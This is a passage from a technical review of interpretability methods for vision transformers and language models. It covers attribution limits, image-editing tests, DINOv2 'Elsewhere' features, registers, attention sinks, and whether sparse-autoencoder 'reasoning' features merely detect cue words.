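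The theorem covers two of the attribution methods that Han and colleagues tried, integrated gradients and the Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates. It doesn't cover AttnLRP as they used it, because some relevance is lost at each softmax and the patch scores no longer add up to the activation. That doesn't make AttnLRP's scores reliable, and "the pills caused this activation" is still a claim about what would happen if the pills changed.

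The negative results of Bilodeau and colleagues rely on highly nonlinear models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution can also fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and shows that scoring groups of inputs can avoid the failure. A group score could show that pills and a frowning face activate a feature only together.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when several equally good models disagree about which feature matters more. A ranking that stays the same across those models must be wrong about at least one. This limits claims about what any network trained on the same data would use, but it doesn't rule out finding what drives a feature in one particular copy of CLIP.

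### Tests with a known answer

A direct way to test an attribution method is to build a network whose mechanism is known. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small convolutional network modelled on a motion detector in fruit flies. Each input is two consecutive frames. The first layer compares neighbouring pixels between frames, and the next compares motion in opposite directions. One output has weights of 1 and −1, so it responds to left-to-right motion when there is no right-to-left motion.

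Standard attribution missed half of this mechanism on a sequence that moved only from left to right, because it can only highlight what the input contains. Looking at the inputs that most strongly activated the output had the same weakness. Hesse and colleagues then computed attributions for the same output on a sequence with motion in both directions, and the right-to-left motion received negative scores. They also searched for inputs that minimised the output, which showed what suppressed it.

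The same could be true of a CLIP feature that fires on pills only when no doctor is present. Checking this would require mapping the feature on photographs where its activation is low. CaFE can't do this in its present form, because a feature that is off has an activation of zero and so has no relevance to send back. The combined patch scores can't be negative anyway. A revised method could start from the value before the ReLU and keep the signs. It could be tested fairly on a small transformer built so that evidence at one token makes a feature fire at another, while a third token suppresses it.

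Many benchmarks instead use object outlines as the correct answer. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional networks and transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and measures localization with object masks. But a network may be relying on something outside the mask, as with the huskies in the snow.

Planting evidence in the images doesn't fully solve this problem either. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution maps tend to follow whatever stands out, whether or not it is informative. If researchers insert a conspicuous artificial lesion into a medical scan, a method that highlights whatever is conspicuous will appear to have found the cause. The paper calls for planted evidence that blends into its surroundings.

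### Editing the photograph

A stronger test for CLIP would change one object in a natural photograph and leave everything else alone. For "Despair", it could work like this:

1. Use the maps on one set of photographs to state a hypothesis: the feature needs both spilled pills and a frowning face.
2. Choose new photographs and write down the expected results before editing them. For example, removing the pills should lower the activation by at least half, while changing the floor should lower it by less than a tenth.
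3. Remove the pills with an image editor that fills the gap realistically.
4. Make edits of equal area at the patches where the feature fires, at random patches, and on another conspicuous object.
5. Run CLIP on every version and record the activation both at the original token and at whichever token now has the highest value.

If the hypothesis is right, removing the pills should have a larger effect than any of the comparison edits. Photographs where the attribution and activation maps disagree are the most informative, because when a feature is active at the same patches that drive it, both maps rank nearly the same patches highest.

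To test whether the feature really needs a combination, researchers would need versions with both objects, with each one alone, and with neither. They could then calculate

$$I = z_{\text{both}} - z_{\text{pills}} - z_{\text{face}} + z_{\text{neither}} .$$

*I* is 1 for a unit that goes from 0 to 1 only when both objects are present, −1 if either object alone is enough, and 0 if the two contribute independently.

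The editing technology already exists. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one at a time from driving scenes and fills the gaps with realistic inpainting to study what driving models respond to. But an inpainter can restore the evidence it was meant to remove, as happened with the rose hips. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* warns that an image editor may also alter parts of the image outside the filled area, but pasting the original pixels back into those parts would fix this.

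*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test for individual neurons in vision models. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes another concept based on the scores so far, and this repeats for ten rounds. One neuron initially labelled "pool table" turned out to respond more strongly to weightlifting. The generated pictures test whether a concept is sufficient to activate the neuron. To test whether it is also necessary, Zaigrajew and colleagues use an image editor to remove the labelled concept from existing images and measure how far the activation falls. But these edits start from a verbal label, so they don't test whether an attribution map has found the right patches.

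Predicting the result beforehand matters because people can find a plausible story for almost any set of highlighted patches. *From Activation to Intervention* includes a prediction test for 1,000 features at a time. A language model sees an explanation of a feature and has to choose which of two new photographs activates it more. The photographs in each pair are similar overall but differ strongly in the feature's activation. For bird photographs and SigLIP 2, a vision model related to CLIP, the accuracy was:

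| Explanation shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Written description | 59.8% |
| Images with high activation | 61.0% |
| Images with high and low activation | 67.9% |
| The same, plus reconstructed images with the feature strengthened or weakened | 69.2% |

Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so a convincing-sounding written description may do little to help predict a feature's behaviour. Low-activation examples helped most, probably because they rule out explanations that fit all the high-activation ones. Even a correct choice doesn't isolate a cause, since two natural photographs differ in many ways. Comparing a photograph with an edited copy of it would come much closer.

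### Steering reveals effects

Changing a feature directly is easier than editing an object, but it shows how the feature affects the model's output, not which inputs activate the feature. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the network's internal vectors and observing what happens later in the network. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models a plain white image, added one SAE feature at every position in the image encoder, and asked the model what it saw. Nothing in the blank image could have activated the feature.

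They also checked how well these descriptions predict what activates the feature, by generating pictures from each description and comparing the feature's activation on them with its activation on random photographs. For Gemma 3, a generated picture had the higher activation 67.5 percent of the time when the description came from steering, and 79.1 percent when it came from the images that activated the feature most, with the active regions marked. So a feature's effects provide some information about what activates it, but less than examples of activating images do.

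The gap can be larger for individual features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes a language-model feature that activates strongly on words like "primary". Strengthening it made the model repeat "school", the word that often comes next. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the contexts in which a feature activates do not always predict the effects of changing it.

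Steering can still suggest hypotheses that the top images don't. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features for which descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in how well they matched the active regions. With heatmaps on InternVL3, another vision-language model, the descriptions from top images named an animal for 125 features that appeared to represent the background. The descriptions from steering never made this mistake. For one feature, the top images suggested "bird perched on a branch", but steering produced a description of dense, intertwining branches with berries. Removing the bird from those photographs and leaving the branches would test which of the two activates the feature.

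## DINOv2: features that fire away from the object

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on images without labels or captions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found sparse-autoencoder features in one of these models that fire on much of the image but not on the object they depend on, and called them "Elsewhere" concepts. These features follow a regular pattern, unlike CLIP's non-local features, which often fired at positions that looked arbitrary. On a photograph of a rabbit, an Elsewhere feature fires on the surroundings but not on the rabbit.

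### The dictionary

The model, DINOv2-B, turns an image into 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, a class token and four extra tokens called registers. The class token and registers don't correspond to any patch. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 features, eight of them active per token, on the model's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images. They required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, because ordinary SAEs tend to learn different features from one training run to the next. The SAE reproduced more than 88 percent of the variance in the activations.

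They then ranked the features by importance for classification. A linear classifier on top of DINOv2 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the model's activations. The SAE approximates those activations as a sum of features, so the class score is also roughly a weighted sum of features. A feature's importance is its average activation times its weight. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features was an Elsewhere feature. Because the ranking only measures a feature's effect on the class score, finding out what makes it fire took a separate experiment.

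### Two maps of the same feature

Fel and colleagues show two maps for each Elsewhere feature. One marks the tokens where the feature fires, which are in the background, and the other marks the parts of the image that the feature depends on, which are on the animal.

They computed the second map with RISE, the random-masking method from the section on covering parts of the image. For each map, they ran DINOv2 and the SAE on 8,000 masked copies of the image *x* and recorded the feature's activation *f*. With *m* for the random mask, the score of location *i* is the average activation over the masks that left it visible:

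$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m)\,\big|\,m_i = 1\big].$$

A location with no influence on the feature gets the average activation over all masks, not zero, so only the differences between locations are meaningful. The formula also requires *f* to be a single number, but the feature has a separate activation at each of the 261 tokens. The map can depend on whether *f* is the activation at one token, the highest activation or the sum.

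This map is better evidence about causes than the CLIP maps because the researchers masked the image thousands of times and measured the feature each time. The CLIP maps came from tracing relevance backwards through a single unaltered run. As usual with masking, though, the masked images look unlike anything in the training data.

### "Not the object, but the object exists"

Fel and colleagues interpret an Elsewhere feature as indicating that the object is in the image but not at that token. They suggest that this helps classification because the classifier averages over all the patches. If the background tokens also carry evidence for "rabbit", that evidence remains when something hides part of the rabbit.

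The second map supports the first half of this interpretation and hides the second half. Consider an image with three patches, which show a rabbit's head, its body and some grass. An Elsewhere feature fires at a patch if part of the rabbit is visible in another patch and none of it is visible in this one. A simpler "presence" feature fires at every patch whenever any part of the rabbit is visible. If random masks leave each patch visible half the time, RISE gives these scores:

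| Feature and token | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere, at the grass | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Presence, at the grass | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Elsewhere, at the head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Presence, at the head | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Elsewhere, summed over all tokens | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The two features have identical maps at the grass token, and both highlight the rabbit. Someone who saw only this map would probably label the Elsewhere feature "rabbit". Summing the activations over all the tokens doesn't help, because the rabbit still gets the highest scores.

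The negation appears only in the map for the head token, where the Elsewhere feature is off in the original photograph. The head's score of 0 is below the average activation of 0.25, so showing the head lowers the activation, while showing the body raises it. Researchers rarely make maps for tokens where a feature is off, and methods that start from the feature's activation, such as CaFE, can't make them.

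The first map distinguishes the two features, because the presence feature would fire on the rabbit too. The case for a negation therefore depends on both maps. But the first map doesn't show why the feature is off on the rabbit, and there are at least two other possible reasons.

The SAE itself could explain why the feature fires away from the rabbit. Only about eight features are active per token, so features for fur, ears and eyes might take all the places at the rabbit's tokens and push out a general "rabbit" feature that would otherwise fire there. Researchers could check this by looking at the feature's value before the SAE discards the weaker activations. Alternatively, the feature might detect background in photographs of rabbits. Adding a cat next to the rabbit would help distinguish a background detector from a feature that means "the rabbit is somewhere else", because only the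 latter should fire on the cat.

A feature that signals absence would have precedent, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found sparse activations of this kind in vision models. There is good evidence that DINOv2's Elsewhere features depend on the object, but the evidence that they represent "not here" is weaker and consists mostly of examples.

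### How far attention reaches

A unit in an early layer of a convolutional network couldn't behave like this, because the rabbit would lie outside its theoretical receptive field. But a vision transformer unit's theoretical receptive field is the whole image after a single attention layer, so any part of the image could influence it.

What a token can receive and what it does receive are different matters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the standard vision transformer, measured how far attention reaches in practice with the average attention distance. If $p_i$ is the position of patch *i* and $a_{ij}$ is the attention that patch *i* pays to patch *j*, the distance for one attention head over *n* patches is

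$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert .$$

For an image 224 pixels wide, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a mean attention distance of about 117 pixels. Some heads in the lowest layers already attended across the image while others stayed local, and attention distance grew with depth.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) repeated the measurement on 5,000 images. In the large models, the two lowest layers had both local and long-range heads, while the two highest had only long-range heads. The local heads depended on the amount of training data. When the researchers trained the same designs on ImageNet alone, without a much larger collection of images, the early layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse.

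They also computed effective receptive fields from gradients, averaged over 32 images. ResNet fields grew gradually from layer to layer, whereas the transformers' fields changed from local to global about halfway through the network. Even then, the patch at the token's own position had an unusually strong influence. The residual connection caused this central peak, which was much weaker when they measured the field before that connection. In the final layer, tokens were still most similar to the image content at their own positions. This helps explain why most CLIP features fire near their evidence even though the architecture doesn't require it.

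Attention distance can understate how much information comes from distant patches. A head that puts 90 percent of its attention on its own patch and 10 percent on a patch 200 pixels away has an average distance of only 20 pixels. If the distant patch has a large value vector, it could supply most of the head's output. Influence also accumulates over many layers, which a single head's average distance doesn't measure.

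The same caution applies to a more recent result on image generators. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* that attention is mostly local in diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. In PixArt, a transformer with a 64 × 64 grid of positions, more than 80 percent of the attention signal was within a 10 × 10 region around each position. In most layers, the smallest square containing 80 percent of the signal was less than 15 positions wide for PixArt and less than 20 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

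However, Dong and colleagues took these measurements after filtering the smooth, slowly varying part out of each attention map. This filter removes attention that is spread thinly over the whole image, so the figures describe only the sharp part of attention. The researchers acknowledge this broad component, and the convolutional blocks they designed to replace attention include an averaging branch to reproduce it.

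Their intervention is more convincing. They replaced every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion with one that could attend only within a window 13 positions wide, and the example images remained sharp and coherent. The model evidently doesn't need direct long-range attention in any layer. But information can still cross the image over several layers. Each layer can move it up to six positions, so eleven layers would be enough to cross a 64-wide grid. An attribution map for a late unit in such a model could therefore still highlight something on the far side of the image.

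### Global information in patches of plain background

In large vision transformers, some patches stop representing their own part of the image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that 2.37 percent of the tokens in the largest DINOv2 model had vectors longer than 150, while most were shorter than 100. These outliers appeared at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in uniform background.

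The researchers trained simple linear models to read information from individual tokens:

| What the linear model predicts | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The patch's own pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| Model of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Model of car in the image (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

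So an outlier token contains less information about its own patch, and far more about the whole image, than an ordinary token does. Darcet and colleagues propose that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful content and reuses their tokens as storage. If an SAE feature for cars fires at such a token, an accurate attribution map should still highlight the car.

Jiang and colleagues showed that the position of these tokens is close to arbitrary. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else, the outlier appeared at that patch. They could also move it to an extra blank token outside the image, which hardly changed the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet (77.5 percent, compared with 77.4). Switching the neurons off completely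 lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 percent on a related test, so the model depends on this computation even though its location matters little. A feature that fires on an outlier token could therefore fire on a different patch even if the object in the photograph has not moved.

Researchers define outliers in different ways. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) defines them as the 2 percent of tokens with the longest vectors in each model. Every model has outliers by this definition, so this definition can't show whether they form a separate group, as they clearly did in the largest DINOv2 model.

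### Registers tidy the activation map

Darcet and colleagues' solution was to add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input. The model could use them during its computation, and they were discarded at the end. After training with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches, and the patch features became smoother. On one test of finding objects without labels, DINOv2's score rose from 35.3 to 55.4, but OpenCLIP's fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

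Even without the long vectors, the background still carries some information about the object. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, compared each patch's final vector with the class token's and checked whether the most similar patch was inside a box drawn around the object. It was in 42.7 percent of images for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 41.5 percent with registers, and 68.4 percent for a ResNet.

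They also masked patches of the input to find out which ones the classification depended on. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the class token, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar patches first made accuracy fall sharply. The background tokens therefore resembled the class token, which summarizes the image, but the classification didn't depend on the pixels beneath them. This shows that an activation map can differ from a map of the necessary evidence across a whole network. Adding registers had almost no effect on the background tokens' resemblance to the class token.

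Shi and colleagues blame "lazy aggregation", in which the model uses plentiful background tokens as a shortcut for representing the whole image. Long-range attention appears to contribute. When they restricted every attention layer of a smaller model to windows 4 patches wide, the share of images whose most similar patch was on the object rose from 50.1 to 59.8 percent. But accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent, so long-range attention had also been useful to the model.

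An activation map over the patches would also be blank for any feature that fires only on registers, because registers have no position in the image. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of these features, compared with a single feature that fires only on the class token. The register features seem to respond to properties of the whole scene, such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. An attribution map could still trace their activation back to the pixels, but for a property like motion blur it might reasonably cover the entire image.

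Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer some further support for this description in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*. They studied registers added to models after training and found a consistent but moderate correlation between the registers' features and the amount of smooth, large-scale structure in the image.

### What the class token reads

Attention from the class token to the patches is a popular way to show which parts of an image a transformer relied on. These maps usually look cleaner in models with registers. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether the maps are also accurate by letting the last attention layer of DINOv2 read only the patches or only the registers.

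In the small and base models, reading only the patches gave almost the same representation of the images as reading everything. In the giant model, the representation came mostly from the registers. For one photograph, the output from the patches alone had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two vectors were almost exactly at right angles. The attention map for that photograph looked tidy, but it showed a part of the computation that had almost nothing to do with the result.

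Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem, because the class token can also carry information from earlier layers. In the giant model without registers, most of the class token's final vector came through its residual connection from earlier layers, and the last layer made only small corrections. An attribution method has to trace the registers and the class token back through the earlier layers to find the patches that supplied their contents, because a map of the last layer's attention covers only the final step.

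### How the object reaches the background

Information can also flow from the class token back into the patches. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traced this flow in the large DINOv2 model using 100 photographs with outlined objects. It examined "rogue" background patches, which receive more attention from the class token in the last layer than any patch on the object does.

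These patches first paid unusually close attention to the class token, at around layers 13 to 15. Their vectors began to lengthen sharply at around layer 17, and only then did the class token start to concentrate on them. To test whether the first step caused the others, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could pay to the class token and shared out the excess among the other tokens:

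| Maximum attention to the class token | Vector length, rogue patches | Vector length, object patches | Class token's attention to rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 57 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 0.12 |

Both effects weakened as the limit became stricter, which is good evidence that reading the class token is one of their causes. It isn't the only cause, because even with that route completely blocked, rogue patches had vectors more than twice as long as those of ordinary background patches, whose average length was 49. The object's patches can also send information directly to the background.

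For a feature at a rogue patch, an attribution method may have to trace the evidence from the background to the class token and then to the object. A map of direct attention between patches would not show this route.

### Heavy attention with little to pass on

A token that draws attention from many others is called an attention sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds in vision transformers, which look the same in an attention map. A near-null sink has a value vector close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens. A broadcast sink has a value vector of normal size, so the head adds much the same vector to all the other tokens. When the model had registers, they took over most of both roles.

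A raw attention map makes a near-null sink look like the most important part of the image. Methods that multiply attention by value avoid this mistake but can underestimate the sink's importance. Suppose a head gives 90 percent of its attention to a sink with a value of 0 and 10 percent to a patch with a value of 10. The output is 1, and the sink contributes nothing to it. But if we removed the sink, all the attention would go to the patch and the output would rise to 10, so the sink keeps the head's output small. Fesser and colleagues found that in real models, too, setting a near-null sink's value to zero made little difference, but removing the attention to it was much more disruptive.

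AttnLRP, the relevance method used on CLIP, can partly detect this through its rule for softmax. These weights arise when the patch's match with the query is 0 and the sink's is 2.20, and the rule then gives the sink's match a relevance of −0.99. The negative sign is correct, but a map that combines scores by their length, as the CLIP maps do, would discard it.

Broadcast sinks cause a different problem. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, replacing a sink's value with one from another photograph changed the final patch vectors much less than inserting an ordinary token's value, so what the sink added was largely the same for every image. If that constant helps activate a feature, an attribution method may credit the pixels behind the sink, even though almost any other picture would have had the same effect. Comparing the activation with its value on ordinary photographs, instead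 of with zero, would cancel most of this contribution.

These findings don't fully explain the Elsewhere features. Darcet and colleagues saw the long outlier vectors only in DINOv2 models larger than the base size, and in only about 2 percent of tokens, whereas an Elsewhere feature fires across much of the background. It would be useful to apply the limit that Ma and colleagues used, which stops patches from attending to the class token. If an Elsewhere feature then stopped firing, information about the rabbit must have reached the background through the class token. If it kept firing, the same test on the registers and on direct attention to the rabbit's patches would narrow down the alternatives.

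## Language models: which words switch a feature on

A sparse-autoencoder feature in a language model can also fire away from the words that switch it on. Because information in most language models flows only forwards, a feature that fires at the fortieth token can depend on any of the first forty tokens, but not on later ones.

Text is easier to alter than a photograph, where covering a region means choosing what to put in the gap. Replacing "wait" with "then" leaves an ordinary sentence and can't affect activations at earlier tokens. Inserting a word is a slightly less controlled change, because it also shifts every later word by one position and may produce an odd sentence.

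The words that switch a feature on are often very close to where it fires. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, fed single tokens and short sequences to GPT-2 small, an early language model. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a public set of SAEs mainly represent common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent represent common pairs. In layer 8, a minority of features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features tended to have more interesting meanings. Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that many features represent short sequences because these recur so often in the training data that an SAE reduces its error most by learning them.

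### Inserting words into unrelated text

A feature that detects a common word can appear to detect something more abstract. To find features that represent reasoning, researchers often compare a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with its activations on other text, and pick the features that are more active on the solutions. But these solutions also contain more words such as "wait", "first" and "let's". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such words are enough to activate the features.

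They studied six open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and rule for ranking features. One dataset contained hard mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other contained general questions with written-out reasoning. The non-reasoning text came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. For each configuration, they did the following:

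1. Cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens and record each feature's highest activation in each piece.
2. Rank the features by how much more active they are on reasoning text, and keep the top 100.
3. For each feature, find the tokens and short phrases on which it is most active on average in the reasoning text.
4. Insert a few of these into 500 non-reasoning texts. The eight ways of doing this included putting three tokens at the start and scattering them through the text.
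5. Compare the activations with those on 500 unmodified non-reasoning texts, and classify the feature by whichever insertion method had the largest effect.

The measure of effect was Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}} - \bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}} .$$

Ma and colleagues counted a *d* of at least 0.8 as a large effect, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as small, provided the difference was statistically significant. They called all other features context-dependent. Some of the results, in numbers of features:

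| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Context-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | Mathematics | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

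Between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded to insertion in the 14 main configurations, and between 43 and 96 percent did across all 22. These shares are high given that three tokens make up only about 5 percent of a 64-token text, but they include small effects. With a *d* of 0.2, the activations on altered and unaltered texts mostly overlap. In the main configurations, 23 to 66 percent of features had a large effect, and almost none of the Gemma 2 2B features did.

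Inserted words also don't always activate a feature as strongly as reasoning text does. For the Gemma 3 12B features in the table, insertion raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. But a few very active features dominate these means. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on reasoning text.

The ranking also selected different features for different datasets. In layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, only 11 features ranked in the top 100 for both mathematics and general questions. If the ranking had found features for reasoning in general, the two lists should have overlapped much more.

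### The search for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then tested the context-dependent features, up to 20 per configuration, using another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. They gave Gemini the tokens and passages that activated a feature most, and it proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning texts that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that should not. A non-reasoning text counted if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5 percent of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind, with five attempts at each per round.

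None of the 248 features analysed in the main configurations, and none in the other eight, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One Gemma 3 4B feature was active on passages in which a writer planned an answer to a question about image captioning or humour. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detects a purpose followed by ordered steps and words of obligation, as in "To do this, I first need to". The feature also fired strongly on advice to hikers crossing a mountain pass, but not on paraphrases of the original passages that kept their content and dropped this construction.

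The hiking example is good evidence against a feature for abstract reasoning, but planning a route in ordered steps is arguably a kind of reasoning. The test is also hard to pass, because Gemini could make 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes. Gemini also made the final classification. Running the same search on features with an uncontroversial meaning, such as text in French, would show how many of them pass.

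Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour cue words. Suppose reasoning always adds the same cue direction $v_1$ to the model's activations, along with a component *g* that varies from one passage to the next and is spread over *k* − 1 other directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Even if the SAE's dictionary contains all *k* directions, the usual sparsity penalty λ shrinks each coefficient towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. With *a* = *b* = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 varying directions, the cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.75, so the cue keeps 56 percent of its squared length. The varying part has the same total size, but it is spread over 100 directions, so its typical coefficient is only 0.1. Almost all of these coefficients fall below 0.25 and become zero, leaving only about 0.2 percent of the varying part's squared length in the code.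 Ma and colleagues treat this simplified model as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

They also limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activations. A feature could respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or a model could spread its representation of reasoning over many features. The pieces were also only 64 tokens long, so they were unlikely to reveal a feature that depends on a long argument.

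### What drove the feature in the original passage

Inserting a word into a text tests the word's causal effect on a feature. If adding "wait" to a recipe activates the feature, the word is sufficient to activate it in that recipe. The result doesn't establish what activated the feature in the passage where researchers first noticed it.

Suppose a feature responds either to the word "wait" or to a contradiction between two statements. The solution "The total is 12. Wait, it has to be odd" contains both. Inserting "wait" into a recipe activates the feature, so the word is sufficient there. Deleting "wait" from the solution leaves the feature active because the contradiction remains, so the word is not necessary in that text. A researcher who ran only the insertion test would probably call the feature a "wait" detector.

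Ma and colleagues' paraphrases start from the original passages but change vocabulary, grammar and style all at once, so when a feature stops firing, researchers can't tell which change was responsible. Replacing one word at a time would be more informative. Researchers could then replace pairs of words, in case either word alone is enough to activate the feature. The feature may also fire at the replaced word, so they would need to record its highest activation anywhere in the passage as well as its activation at the original position.

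Attribution could suggest which words to replace.

### Reading preferred tokens from the weights

The fastest way to list candidate words for an SAE feature is to compare its encoder weights with the model's token embeddings, which requires no text. Feature *k* has a row $W_k$ in the encoder matrix, and each token *v* in the vocabulary has an embedding $e_v$, the vector that represents it at the input to the first layer. The inner product $W_k \cdot e_v$ measures how strongly the embedding points in the direction the feature responds to. If $W_k$ = (2, −1), a token with embedding (3, 1) scores 5 and one with embedding (0, 2) scores −2. The highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary are the candidates.

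*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) counted how many features have a coherent set of preferred tokens. A feature passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the earliest layers passed, but the share fell quickly and was negligible after the first third of the network. This makes sense because attention and other layers have added a lot of information about the context to the vector that a later layer's encoder reads.

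In the Gemma 2 models, the share fell in the middle layers and rose again near the output. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict the next token, so a late feature's list of "preferred" tokens may contain the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. The rise therefore probably doesn't mean that late features detect particular input words.

Liu and Deng also switched features off and measured the change in the model's prediction of the associated token. In 88 to 100 percent of comparisons, the change was larger than for a matched feature without a coherent set of tokens. This confirms that the features affect the output, but Liu and Deng point out that it is the wrong test for preferred input tokens. A suitable test would give the model those tokens and record whether the feature fires, as Dooms and Wilhelm did with GPT-2.

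### Gradients back to the words

To score the words of a particular passage, one can continue the gradient through the SAE's encoder and back to the embeddings. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the passage's *j*th token, *h* the vector that the SAE reads and $z_k$ the feature's activation. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial e_j} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_j} .$$

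For a ReLU encoder, the first factor is $W_k$ if the feature is on and zero if it is off. The second factor describes how a change in the word's embedding affects the language model's activations at the token where the feature fires. Multiplying the product of these factors elementwise by $e_j$ and summing the entries gives one gradient-times-input score per token.

Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, used this chain rule in a language model that they had trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from clinical data. They added up the gradients of all the features, weighting each by its importance $\psi_k$ to the diagnosis:

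$$\Phi = \sum_k \psi_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial e} .$$

This sum explains the diagnosis, much like the conductance scores described earlier. Setting one feature's weight to 1 and all the others to 0 would explain that feature.

The main result is that a learned combination of six attribution methods gave more stable explanations with an SAE than without one. For Alzheimer's patients, using the SAE reduced a measure of the explanation's sensitivity to small input changes from 5.1 to 1.6. But the combination's training included this measure, and a stable explanation can still highlight the wrong words. Replacing the highlighted words and measuring the feature's activation would be a more direct check.

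Gradients have an extra weakness in text because no word is a tiny step away from "wait". Replacing it with any other word is a large jump to a point where the gradient may be quite different.

Gradients are also noisy in deep networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with RelP, a method related to relevance propagation, on how well they find the internal units that make a verb agree with its subject. RelP did better in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour on this task almost perfectly, so SAE features aren't always necessary for this kind of analysis.

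RelP gets its cleaner scores by treating parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation step. Attribution graphs use a similar simplification. The RelP experiment scored units by their effect on the output, but the same backward pass could start from a feature and run back to the input words.

### Attribution graphs

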